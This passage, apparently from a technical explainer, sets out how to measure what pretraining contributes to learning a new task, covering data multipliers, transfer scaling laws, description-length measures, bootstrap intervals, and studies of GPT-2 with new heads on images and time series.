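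Finally, the tester repeats each run with several *seeds*, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. Among the 30 combinations of model and dataset that Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned, 23 showed an average gain from pretraining over five seeds, but only 5 of the gains were more than twice the spread between seeds. On a single seed, one model seemed to lose 0.060 from pretraining, but over all five it gained 0.059 on average. Seeds should change which examples are drawn as well as the starting weights, or the results will look more certain than they are. Repeating runs with different seeds doesn't measure how much a second pretrained chess network would differ from the first, and most published models have only one network.

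### Scoring the answer

The chess network's new head picks each sum from 199 options, so its score is the share of sums it gets right. Scoring is harder for a language model that writes out "17+25=42". No model could predict the 17 or the 25, so the tester should score only the tokens of the answer, and count an answer as right only if all of it is right. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that small transformers trained to add four numbers learned the high digits before the low ones, so scoring each digit separately would give a model credit for estimating the size of the total.

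The model should also write the whole answer without being given any of the correct digits. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the leading digits of a sum contain information about the rest. For instance, if two single-digit numbers add up to 10 or more, the last digit of the total is more likely to be small. Some evaluations give the model this information by supplying the correct first digit before asking for the second.

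The order in which a model writes the digits of a sum can favour either the pretrained model or the one trained from scratch. Lee and colleagues found that transformers trained from scratch needed far fewer examples when they wrote the answer backwards, starting with the units, because each digit then depends on less of the problem. For models pretrained on ordinary text, the backward format could interfere with what they had already learned. A tester who uses only one format may therefore create or hide a gap between the two models. Having each model choose the whole answer at once from the 199 possible sums avoids this.

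### How long to train the fresh model

The best-known warning about unfair comparisons comes from object detection, the task of finding the objects in a photograph and drawing boxes around them. Researchers usually built detectors from networks pretrained on ImageNet. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested whether this was necessary, using 118,000 training images and scoring the detectors by average precision, which runs to 100. After 180,000 steps, a usual length for fine-tuning, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, they scored 41.1 and 41.3. Others had chosen the settings for pretrained detectors, so if anything the comparison favoured pretraining.

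The detector trained from scratch needed more training steps than the pretrained one, but no more labelled images. Kaiming He and colleagues then reduced the number of images and chose new settings to suit the pretrained detector.

| Training images | Pretrained | Fresh |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 images, the detector trained from scratch needed 220,000 steps to match what the pretrained one achieved in 60,000. With 1,000 images, it never caught up. It eventually fitted the training images just as closely as the pretrained detector did, so the problem was too few examples rather than too few training steps. A separate search for its best settings raised its score only to 5.4.

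The gap at 118,000 images was not evidence of latent ability, because longer training removed it. The gap at 1,000 images is evidence that ImageNet training supplied something the examples did not, but not that the pretrained network could already detect objects. He and colleagues mention edges and textures, which are reusable features, as things a fresh network has to learn and a pretrained one has already learned.

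Later work has given mixed results. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) tuned the settings separately for each kind of starting weights. Fresh detectors needed about 400 passes through the data and pretrained ones about 100, but detectors from two of the pretraining methods scored below the fresh one. Graemer and Di Caprio also trained their fresh networks for longer, but the pretrained networks stayed 3.4 to 4.3 points ahead at classifying cells. They used the same optimisation settings for both, so separate tuning might have narrowed the gap. Even so, longer training doesn't guarantee that a fresh model will catch up.

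### When the fresh model is too large

The comparison is still unfair in one way. An untrained network with 270 million weights has 900,000 for each of the 300 training sums, and countless settings of those weights fit these sums but get others wrong. The chess network is just as large, but its starting weights make some of these solutions much more likely than others. Part of the gap between the two networks may therefore be due to how unsuitable a huge untrained network is for learning addition from 300 examples.

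The remedy is to also train smaller networks from scratch. Lee and colleagues trained transformers with 10.6 million weights to do addition. For EEG, Jeon and colleagues trained a compact network called EEGNet from scratch. It scored 0.863 at recognising abnormal recordings, compared with 0.874 for the best fine-tuned pretrained model.

A larger comparison model sometimes does better than a smaller one. When Zhong and Andreas trained all the weights of their two-layer transformers, a network with 16 features checked brackets perfectly, while one with 1,024 features got 92.3 per cent right. On ten-digit addition, the larger network was perfect and the smaller one got 67.5 per cent right. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a much larger detector from scratch on the full dataset without noticeable overfitting, and it scored 50.9, against 50.3 with pretraining.

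The tester should therefore try fresh networks of several sizes and use the validation questions to pick the best one for each training set. The fresh network of the original size is still needed, because only it has the same architecture as the pretrained one, but the best fresh network gives a fairer estimate of how much can be learned from the examples alone. If a fresh network with 10 million weights reached 90 per cent after 600 sums instead of 3,000, the chess network's advantage would shrink from tenfold to twofold.

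## How is the gap between two learning curves measured?

The tenfold and twofold advantages both describe the curves at 90 per cent accuracy, and at another score they could be quite different. Suppose the tester moves on to adding numbers up to 999, which gives a million possible questions, and gets these invented results:

| Score on unseen sums | Examples the pretrained network needs | Examples the fresh network needs | Data multiplier | Effective data transferred |
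|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 8,000 | 16 | 7,500 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 | 12,000 |

The *data multiplier* is the number of examples a comparison model needs to reach a given score, divided by the number the pretrained model needs. The *effective data transferred* is the difference between those two numbers, or how many examples pretraining saves. As the target score rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the multiplier falls from 16 to 4, but the effective data transferred rises from 7,500 to 12,000. Pretraining saves more examples at the higher score, but they are a smaller share of what the comparison model needs. A tester who publishes only the multiplier at 80 per cent will therefore seem to have found a much stronger effect than one who publishes only the multiplier at 90 per cent.

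Multipliers are convenient when there are several comparison models because they can be multiplied together. If the unrelated-pretraining control needs 2,000 examples to reach 80 per cent, it has a multiplier of 4 over the fresh network, and the chess network has a multiplier of 4 over the control, which gives the original 16. Only the chess network's multiplier over the control can be due to anything specific to chess.

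### Fixing the score or fixing the data

The tester could also fix the number of examples and compare the scores. At 8,000 examples the fresh network gets 80 per cent and the pretrained one somewhat over 90, which looks like a modest gap beside a multiplier of 16. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, argue against comparing models this way, because the ranking can depend on how much data the tester has.

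They illustrate this with an artificial task in which the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. One learner gets the raw bits, and the other gets only a hint, which is the right answer with occasional random errors. If the hint is right 90 per cent of the time, the second learner scores 90 per cent immediately and never improves. The first learner can work out the hidden subset exactly, but needs about as many examples as there are bits. The hint therefore looks better until there is enough data to work out the subset.

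The same thing happened with real data. Whitney and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise handwritten digits from raw pixels, from the features of a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 photographs, or from the features of a network trained to compress the digit images. With 60 examples, the compressed features gave the lowest loss, at 0.70, against 0.88 for the photograph features and 1.54 for the pixels. With about 32,000 examples, the compressed features were the worst of the three.

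Whitney and colleagues therefore fix the target and count the examples needed to reach it, which they call the *sample complexity*. A data multiplier is the ratio of two sample complexities. To reach a loss of 0.1, the classifier needed 3,395 examples with the photograph features and 31,936 with the pixels, so the multiplier was about 9. With the compressed features, the classifier did not reach that loss even with all 31,936 examples.

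The tester still has to choose a target. For research comparisons, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on all the available raw data and using its validation loss as the target, which ensures the target is attainable. For a practical system, the target should be the performance its task requires. A test for latent ability rarely has such a requirement, so the tester should choose two or three target scores before seeing the curves and report the multiplier at each.

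### Laws that predict the gap

Effective data transferred is the measure that Hernandez and colleagues used in 2021 to compare English-pretrained and fresh models on Python code. They found that when Python was scarce, a simple formula described it well:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, both in characters of Python. N is the number of weights in the model, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and positions. For English to Python, the fitted constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. When D_T is much larger than D_F, the multiplier is approximately

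D_T ÷ D_F = k · N^β ÷ D_F^(1−α)

For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a multiplier of about 475. Hernandez and colleagues read roughly 1,000 off the curves, so the formula may be wrong by a factor of two for a single model even though it fits well overall. The formula also predicts that the multiplier falls by a factor of 6.6 with ten times as much fine-tuning data and rises by a factor of 2.4 with a model ten times larger.

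Hernandez and colleagues use α to measure how close the two domains are, and a smaller α means they are closer. If α were 0, pretraining would be worth the same number of characters regardless of how much Python the model was then trained on. If α were 1, the transferred data would grow in proportion to the fine-tuning data, and the multiplier would stay constant. The distance from English to Python measured this way may differ from the distance from Python to English.

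They also pretrained models on an even mixture of English and non-Python code. This lowered α to 0.096 and made k about eleven times larger, but β stayed at 0.38. They suggest that β depends only on the architecture and the target domain, and that it measures how well the architecture generalises there, but two pretraining mixtures are weak evidence for this.

Some of the apparent transfer might have come from Python already in the English text. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as if they had trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3 per cent of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much Python to the pretraining data. If stray Python had explained the original result, the addition should have doubled the effective data. Instead, the effective data grew to 4.5 times its original amount, so they concluded that most of the effect was real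 transfer from English.

The constants are now mainly of historical interest and are not a sound basis for predicting, for example, how fast a chess model will learn to add. They describe one pair of domains, and the models' settings came from earlier work on training from scratch on ordinary text. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise. The law also broke down once a model had more than about a tenth of the data it could benefit from.

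Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, modelled the loss itself. He fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion weights, starting from 15 checkpoints saved during its pretraining, on five datasets. With his exponents written as a and b, to keep them apart from those above, the law is

L = (A · p^(−a) + G) · f^(−b) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The term with A shrinks as pretraining continues, but G, the *transfer gap*, does not. A large G means that even unlimited pretraining would leave the model dependent on fine-tuning data.

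The fitted gap was 2.57 for biographies from a fictional universe and 0.17 for recent mathematics papers. It was 0.55 for the genome of a house cat, slightly lower than the 0.60 for a collection of company emails that was part of the pretraining data. Barnett points out that the genome had the highest irreducible loss of the five datasets, so it offered little to learn. This is a more plausible explanation for its small gap than the language model being well prepared for cat DNA. Random digits would probably show a small transfer gap too, because they also offer little to learn. A small gap is therefore poor evidence of latent ability unless the task has a lot of structure to learn.

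Barnett's law also disagrees with the earlier one about the multiplier. If we set the loss with pretraining equal to the loss without it and solve for the data the fresh model needs, we get

multiplier = ((A + G) ÷ (A · p^(−a) + G))^(1/b)

The solution does not contain f, the amount of fine-tuning data, so the multiplier is the same at every point on the curve. (Barnett gives a different solution, which does not follow from his equation.) Under this law, the invented curves would be impossible because their multiplier falls from 16 to 4.

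This may be due more to the law than to the learning curves. For the fictional biographies, the fitted constants imply that a model with no pretraining would have a loss of more than 100, even with the largest fine-tuning set, while a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11. The law describes what further pretraining does for a model that has already had some, and it is unreliable for the comparison with a fresh model.

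A third formula treats pretraining as a stock of examples already learned. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) proposes

L = B ÷ (D_l + D^c) + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, c describes how hard the task is to learn, and D_l is the *pre-learned data size*. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) later adopted the same form for training on artificial text.

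Such formulas can fit the invented curves and still disagree outside the range of the data. If equal accuracy means equal loss, and the fresh network follows the same law with D_l set to zero, the curves fit with c at about 0.55 and D_l at about 110. Extending that fit back to zero fine-tuning examples makes the pretraining worth about 5,100 examples. The formula of Hernandez and colleagues also fits both points, with α at about 0.23, but extending it back to a single example gives about 1,800. Neither figure means much for the chess network, because these laws come from models that could already produce an answer in the right form before fine-tuning, and the chess network cannot add at all until training has adjusted its random new head.

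Newer scaling laws include more variables. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) fits one formula to the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning data and the size of the model. On its image tasks, pretraining data had the largest influence and fine-tuning data had a comparatively small one. *ATLAS* (2025) uses 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights. It measures how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders the others, and estimates when training from scratch becomes a better use of computing power than fine-tuning a multilingual model.

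Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, ask how an improvement in a model's original domain carries over to new tasks. They pretrained more than 120 models on recordings of the heart's electrical activity, then trained linear heads on the frozen features for other datasets. Their law is

excess loss on the new task ≈ K · (excess loss on the original task)^κ

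Excess loss is the loss above the lowest achievable loss. If κ is above 1, transfer accelerates as the model improves, and if κ is below 1, transfer gives diminishing returns. A tester with only one chess network cannot estimate κ, because the estimate requires a family of models.

The paper also reports that models pretrained without labels were up to 16 times more "data-efficient" than those pretrained with them. Li and colleagues measure efficiency by the exponent that describes how quickly loss falls as pretraining data grows, so the figure is a ratio of two exponents. It doesn't mean that models pretrained without labels needed a sixteenth as many examples.

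### Averaging over a range of scores

A tester who doesn't want to rely on one score can average the horizontal gap between the curves. Le Scao and Rush did this in 2021 to measure how many training examples a prompt is worth to a language model. They compared fine-tuning with a written prompt against fine-tuning with a new classification head. Over the range of scores that both methods reached, they averaged the difference in the number of examples the methods needed to reach the same score. They found that a prompt was often worth hundreds of examples.

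For the invented curves, with straight lines between the two measured scores, the average advantage from 80 to 90 per cent is 9,750 examples, halfway between 7,500 and 12,000. High scores tend to dominate this average of differences because both networks need the most data there. Averaging the logarithms of the multipliers instead gives each proportional saving equal weight. Over the same range, the average multiplier is then 8, the geometric mean of 16 and 4.

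An average also doesn't show at which scores the pretrained network has an advantage. A network that saves many examples at low scores and none at high ones could have the same average as one that does the opposite. The average covers only scores that both models reach, so the weaker model limits the range.

*HTLM* (2021), which presents a language model trained on hypertext, used this measure to compare a prompt containing meaningful answer words with the same prompt containing a random first name in their place. The difference indicates how many examples the meaning of the words is worth, apart from the effect of having a prompt at all. In the chess experiment, the tester could average the advantage over the unrelated-pretraining control in the same way.

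### Measuring the whole curve in bits

A network's loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it assigns to the right answer. The loss is 2 bits if that probability is one in four, and 1 bit if it is one in two. This is also the length of the message needed to tell someone the answer, if the sender and receiver both have the network and use its predictions to build an efficient code.

Donoway and colleagues explain the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a network. Alice has the training questions and their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the first answer, using a code based on the network's predictions. Both then train their copies on that example in exactly the same way, and Alice sends the second answer using the updated predictions. They repeat this until Bob has all the answers. He then also has a trained network identical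 to Alice's, although she never sent him any weights.

The total number of bits she sent is the *prequential code length*:

code length = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the network has trained on it. A network that learns quickly soon predicts the answers well, so its code is short. Whitney and colleagues note that the expected code length is the area under the learning curve when the vertical axis shows loss.

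Computing the code length exactly for a fully trained network would mean retraining from scratch after every new example. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the usual shortcut of working in blocks. With nested training sets of 100, 300 and 1,000 sums, the tester trains one network on the first 100 and scores it on the next 200, then trains another on the first 300 and scores it on the next 700. The runs that produce the learning curve are therefore almost enough to estimate the code length as well.

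Like a comparison at a fixed number of examples, the code length can rank features differently depending on how many examples are used. Whitney and colleagues measured it for a classifier that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, using features from three layers of a pretrained language model. The lowest layer had the shortest code with 461 examples but by far the longest with about 475,000. If some answers are inherently unpredictable, the code also grows without limit as examples are added, because even a perfect model needs bits to encode each new answer.

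Their solution is the *surplus description length* (SDL), which counts only the loss above a target ε:

SDL = sum over i of max(0, L(i) − ε)

Here L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples. Once the network reaches the target and stays there, further examples add nothing to the SDL. On the handwritten digits, with a target of 0.1, the SDL was 261 for the photograph features and 1,837 for the pixels, a ratio of 7. The ratio for the numbers of examples was 9. The two ratios differ because SDL also depends on how bad the predictions were before the network reached the target.

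*Excess description length* (EDL) replaces the chosen target with the loss that the network actually achieves in the end. Donoway and colleagues define it as

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × final test loss

Each loss is measured during the first pass through the data, before the network trains on that example. Training may then continue for many more passes, and the final test loss is measured on unseen examples. Suppose four training examples have first-pass losses of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final test loss is 0.4 bits. The code length is the sum of the first-pass losses, 4.0 bits. The trained network would still need 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 bits to encode four new answers, so the EDL, which is the generalisable information the network took in from its four labels, is 4.0 − 1.6 = 2.4 bits.

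If the best achievable loss were 0.3 bits, the surplus above it would be 4.0 − 1.2 = 2.8 bits. EDL is smaller because this network did not reach that loss. In practice, EDL is easier to use because the tester can calculate it without knowing the best achievable loss.

Using the test loss also stops memorisation from counting towards the EDL. A related quantity, the *regret*, subtracts the final network's loss on the training examples instead. If the network had memorised all four examples, that loss would be close to zero and the regret would be nearly the full 4.0 bits. If the answers are random, the network can learn nothing that carries over to new questions, so the expected EDL is zero. As a check, the tester shuffles the answers among the training questions and confirms that the EDL disappears.

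Researchers had long suspected that the bits in a prequential code include a description of the trained model, since Bob can reconstruct the model from them. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this, in which the regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, but only relative to the weights that the chosen training algorithm tends to produce on those inputs. The result therefore does not measure the size of a network's knowledge independently of how the network learned.

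EDL depends on the training algorithm. A high learning rate may lead to a better final network but worse early predictions, which lengthen the code, and a low rate may do the reverse. Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the algorithm fixed when comparing EDL between models, but pretrained and fresh networks usually need different learning rates. A reasonable compromise is to fix the procedure for choosing the rate and report how much the EDL changes across the rates tried. EDL also depends on the order of the examples, so the tester should give each network the same several orders and average the results.

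EDL is also easy to misread by itself. It is zero for a fresh network that learns nothing, staying at 2 bits on every example and ending with a test loss of 2 bits, but also for a network that predicts every answer perfectly from the start. The tester therefore has to report the improvement in test loss alongside EDL. Donoway and colleagues associate elicitation with an EDL that is small relative to that improvement.

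Learning to use a new head takes some bits even when the ability is already latent in the network. There are 1,999 possible sums of two numbers up to 999, so if a network starts by giving each sum the same probability, encoding the first answer takes about 11 bits, regardless of what the network's body can do. Part of the EDL therefore comes from learning to connect the head to the body. The positive control, which gets the same kind of head, roughly indicates how large that part is.

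### How precise is a multiplier?

A multiplier depends on two estimated crossing points, so an error in either changes it. Wide gaps between training set sizes can make it very uncertain. If the pretrained network passes 80 per cent somewhere between 300 and 1,000 examples, and the one trained from scratch does so somewhere between 3,000 and 10,000, the multiplier could be anything from 3 to 33. Interpolating between the sizes narrows this range, but testing more sizes near the crossing points gives better evidence.

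Variation between runs matters most where a curve is flat. In the invented example, the fresh network climbs from 80 to 90 per cent with a single doubling of its data, while the pretrained one needs three doublings. Suppose each average score is uncertain by 2 points either way. For the fresh network, that is a fifth of a doubling, which changes the estimated number of examples by about 15 per cent. For the pretrained network, it is three-fifths of a doubling, or about 50 per cent. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 1.55, so the multiplier of 16 could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 25, and the multiplier of 4 from 2.6 to 6.2.

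Hernandez and colleagues had the same problem with large datasets, where the two curves were so close together that a small change in a model's performance could greatly change the estimate of transferred data.

The repeated runs, with their new seeds and training sets, show how large the variation is. Whitney and colleagues used eight resampled datasets and sets of starting weights for each point on their digit curves, and four for the larger language task. A confidence interval for the multiplier can then come from a *bootstrap*, which works as follows:

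1. Pick complete runs at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original experiment.
2. Average them into one curve for each network and find where each curve crosses the target.
3. Divide the two numbers of examples and record the ratio.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the ratios.

The tester should resample whole runs rather than single points, because nested training sets make the points in a run depend on one another. If both networks trained on the same draws, their runs should be resampled together as pairs. To summarise the ratios across runs, it is better to average their logarithms and convert the result back to a ratio. For two runs with ratios of 8 and 32, this gives 16, which is twice the smaller and half the larger, while the ordinary average is 20.

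A bootstrap cannot make up for a lack of runs. With three seeds, it can only resample the same three results, so the confidence interval will usually be too narrow.

### When a curve never reaches the target

Sometimes the fresh network never reaches the target score. If it is still below 80 per cent when the tester runs out of data at 6,000 examples, and the pretrained network reached 80 per cent with 500, the multiplier is more than 12. Whitney and colleagues report such results as lower bounds. If neither network reaches the target, there is no multiplier to report. With 60 examples, none of their three kinds of digit features reached the target, although comparing them at that size would still have ranked one of them first.

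The bootstrap can also include lower bounds. When a resampled curve fails to reach the target, its ratio counts as larger than any the data could show. If this happens in more than 2.5 per cent of resamples, the 95 per cent interval has a lower limit but no upper limit.

Fitting a formula to the fresh network's curve and extending it until it crosses the target is risky, especially for addition, where Lee and colleagues saw accuracy jump suddenly. A curve that is flat at 6,000 examples could rise at 7,000 or never rise. If the fresh network really has levelled off below the target, no amount of data would bring it up to the target, and the difference in final scores is the more meaningful result.

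The pretrained network may also pass the target accuracy on the smallest training set, which gives only a lower bound on the multiplier. If it scores 82 per cent with 30 examples and the fresh network needs 8,000 to reach the target of 80 per cent, the multiplier is at least 267. To estimate it more closely, the tester needs even smaller training sets, where the choice of examples can matter more than their number.

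Finally, the curves may cross. Pretraining can hurt when data are plentiful, and the multiplier is then below 1 at high scores, even if it is large at low ones. An average over the whole range might then be close to 1, as if pretraining had made no difference.

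## What happened when language models were given new heads for non-language tasks?

In 2021, two groups of researchers gave GPT-2 new input and output layers and trained it on tasks such as recognising photographs. They disagreed about whether its remaining layers, kept frozen, could replace a fully trained network. The learning rate explained most of the disagreement.

### GPT-2 with a frozen body

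Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, froze GPT-2's attention layers and its feedforward layers, which process each position in the input separately. They trained everything else. When the inputs were small photographs, the trained parts were a new output layer (about 8,000 weights), a new input layer (13,000), the normalisation weights (37,000) and the position embeddings, which mark where each piece of input stands in the sequence (49,000). These total about 106,000 of the model's 117 million weights. None of the trained parts can move information between positions, so only the frozen attention layers could do that.

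There were seven tasks. In bit memory, the model receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half the bits hidden, and must restore it. In bit XOR, it marks the places where two five-bit strings differ. In ListOps, it computes the value of nested expressions, such as the maximum of several digits and the minimum of some others. Two tasks use standard image sets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. In a harder version of the latter, CIFAR-10 LRA, the model receives the photographs in greyscale, one pixel at a time. The last task is to assign a protein to one of 1,195 types of fold.

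Lu and colleagues compared GPT-2's frozen body with three others. The first had random weights at GPT-2's default scale. The second also had random weights, but with each layer's mean and spread matched to the trained GPT-2. They had pretrained the third only on bit memory, which makes it a rough control for unrelated pretraining. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which shows how many times more training steps the default random body needed than the language-pretrained one before it stopped improving.

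| Task | Language-pretrained | Pretrained on bit memory | Random, GPT-2's statistics | Random, default | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.8 | 4× |
| Bit XOR | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40× |
| ListOps | 38.4 | 35.4 | 37.4 | 34.3 | 3× |
| MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 4× |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 56.5 | 61.7 | 1× |
| CIFAR-10 LRA | 38.6 | 36.7 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 2× |
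| Protein folds | 12.7 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 1× |

On bit memory, ListOps and MNIST, random weights with GPT-2's statistics recovered at least three-quarters of GPT-2's advantage over the default random body, so most of the benefit on those tasks seems to come from the size of the weights. On CIFAR-10, however, those weights did worse than the default ones, and pretraining on bit memory added less than a point. The 6.5-point advantage of language pretraining on CIFAR-10 is therefore the best evidence in the table that GPT-2 had learned something useful for images. A transformer pretrained on images, the positive control, scored 72.5 with its body frozen, so language pretraining gave about 60 per cent of the improvement that image pretraining did.

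Pretraining sped up learning most on bit XOR, by 40 times, but the random body also got everything right eventually. Pretraining gave no speed-up on CIFAR-10, where it improved accuracy most clearly, so a tester who measured only training steps would have missed that improvement.

Lu and colleagues also added the trained parts one at a time. These are the accuracies on the two ordinary image tasks:

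| Trained parts | MNIST, pretrained | MNIST, random | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-10, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 23 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| + normalisation weights | 96 | 83 | 54 | 46 |
| + input layer | 98 | 92 | 60 | 56 |
| + position embeddings | 98 | 92 | 68 | 62 |

Training the normalisation weights made the most difference, as Frankle and colleagues had found in random image networks. With only a linear head trained, GPT-2's body was hardly better than a random one, so there is no sign that GPT-2 already computed the answers.

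However, the head-only scores may be too low. On ListOps, the pretrained body scored 15 per cent in this experiment, but 33 per cent when Lu and colleagues stored the body's features once and fitted a linear head to them. A random body scored 17 per cent both times. Both experiments trained only the head, so the first probably did not train it well enough to use the pretrained features.

Their main claim was that the frozen GPT-2 performed about as well as a transformer with all its weights trained from scratch. The comparison was uneven, because the frozen model that scored 72.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 had 36 layers and the fully trained one that scored 70.3 had 3. Several other scores for full training came from earlier papers. Lu and colleagues explained that large transformers were hard to train from scratch on these datasets. When they unfroze all of the 12-layer pretrained GPT-2, its accuracy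 on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.2 to 32.9 per cent. The learning rate, which was the same as for the frozen model, is a more likely cause of this drop than the pretrained weights, since it would be strange if useful weights became so harmful as soon as training could adjust them.

### The same experiment with tuned learning rates

Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with the 12-layer GPT-2. They left out the two bit tasks, which the original models had solved, and the protein task, which the published code did not support. They trained four models on each task, with the body either frozen or trainable and the weights either pretrained or random. For each model they tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best on validation data, and ran three seeds. Lu and colleagues had used 0.001 for everything except proteins, apparently with one seed and no validation set.

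They also had to repair ListOps. The expressions were 500 to 2,000 symbols long, but the software cut them off at 512 and dropped the closing brackets, so no model could have worked out the long ones. The original ListOps scores therefore tell us little about whether GPT-2 can evaluate an expression. The new accuracies, with standard errors, were:

| Model | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA |
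|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9 ± 0.3 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 61.8 ± 0.2 | 44.2 ± 0.3 |
| Frozen, pretrained | 46.1 ± 0.3 | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 66.3 ± 0.0 | 54.7 ± 1.4 |
| Fully trained, random (fresh) | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 98.7 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.7 |
| Fully trained, pretrained | 56.3 ± 0.9 | 99.0 ± 0.0 | 77.7 ± 0.1 | 67.8 ± 0.3 |

The frozen pretrained model scored lower than the model trained from scratch on every task, by more than 7 points on all but MNIST. The original learning rate of 0.001 was just below the point where full training broke down, and any lower rate would have put the fully trained models ahead. On ListOps, the ranking of the four models was different at each learning rate tried between 0.00001 and 0.001.

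The frozen pretrained body beat the frozen random one on every task, so this part of the original result holds. Tuning reduced the gap on MNIST from 6.3 points to 0.5, because a random body with a suitable learning rate also reaches 98 per cent. On CIFAR-10 LRA, tuning increased the gap from 2.5 points to 10.5.

When all the weights were trainable, pretraining clearly helped only on CIFAR-10 LRA, where the lead was 5.8 points according to the paper's table (4.8 according to its text). On MNIST the lead was 0.3 points, and on the other two tasks the model trained from scratch did as well or slightly better. A six-layer version of GPT-2 had the same 5.8-point lead on CIFAR-10 LRA, so the result is not specific to one network size. But longer training might have narrowed the gap, as it did for the object detectors of He and colleagues. After 300,000 steps, the 12-layer model trained from scratch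 classified 74 per cent of its training images correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the pretrained one.

Rothermel and colleagues also counted the steps each model needed to match the frozen pretrained model's best accuracy. With all weights trainable, the fresh model needed 2.4 times as many steps as the pretrained one on MNIST, 1.6 times as many on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 times as many on CIFAR-10 LRA. On ListOps, the fresh model needed only about half as many. Overall, pretraining has a real but modest benefit. GPT-2's features are more useful than random ones for these tasks, but a fresh network trained on the full dataset can usually learn equally good ones.

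Neither study varied the number of training examples, so we can't calculate a data multiplier from either. Rothermel and colleagues always trained on 40,000 photographs for CIFAR-10, in batches of eight. The pretrained model needed 43,000 steps, or nearly nine passes through the same images. A pretrained model and one trained from scratch could perform equally well with 40,000 photographs and still differ greatly with 400, as the results for object detectors also showed.

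Later methods for adapting language models to new kinds of data mostly trained the whole network. ORCA, which Shen and colleagues proposed in *Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning* (2023), first trains a new input layer to make the new data resemble the model's original data in feature space, and then fine-tunes all the weights. García-de-Herreros and colleagues tested the two stages separately in *What Explains the Success of Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning with ORCA?* (2024). Training the input layer first did not help on two-dimensional tasks. On one-dimensional tasks, some of this training was necessary, but more of it did not improve results. Fine-tuning the model mattered most on four of the six datasets. Because ORCA trains all the weights, its good scores are weak evidence that the ability was already latent in the language model.

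### Can language models forecast time series?

The later dispute has mostly been about forecasting series of numbers, such as hourly electricity use. A typical forecasting system cuts the series into short pieces, turns each piece into features with a new input layer, passes the features through a language model and produces the forecast with a new head.

Papers on these forecasters reported large benefits from pretraining. *Context-Alignment* (2025), which presents one such method, reports that the error rose as random weights replaced more of GPT-2's own. *LLM4TS* (2023) reports an average error 18.28 per cent lower than that of the same model trained from scratch, but also 17.78 per cent lower than that of the pretrained model when all its weights were trainable. So pretraining made almost no difference on average when every weight was trainable. The improvement depended on freezing most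 of the model, and a comparison with a frozen random model would be needed to show how much of it was due to language.

*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) tested three popular forecasters built on language models: OneFitsAll, CALF and Time-LLM. OneFitsAll trains the same parts of GPT-2 as Lu and colleagues did. Tan and colleagues made three reduced versions of each forecaster by removing the language model, replacing it with a single new attention layer, or replacing it with a single new transformer block, and then trained them. In 26 comparisons (13 datasets, two measures of error each), one of the three reduced versions beat OneFitsAll 19 times, CALF 22 times and Time-LLM all 26 times. Training Time-LLM on one weather dataset took 3,003 minutes, while the reduced versions took about two minutes.

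These counts exaggerate the case against language models, because each forecaster had to beat three reduced versions of itself. If all four versions were equally good, one of the reduced ones would come first about 19 or 20 times in 26, which is what happened with OneFitsAll. The results for Time-LLM are much harder to explain by chance. They suggest that the forecasting tasks do not need a large model, as good results from a small specialised model would, but they do not show what the language model had learned.

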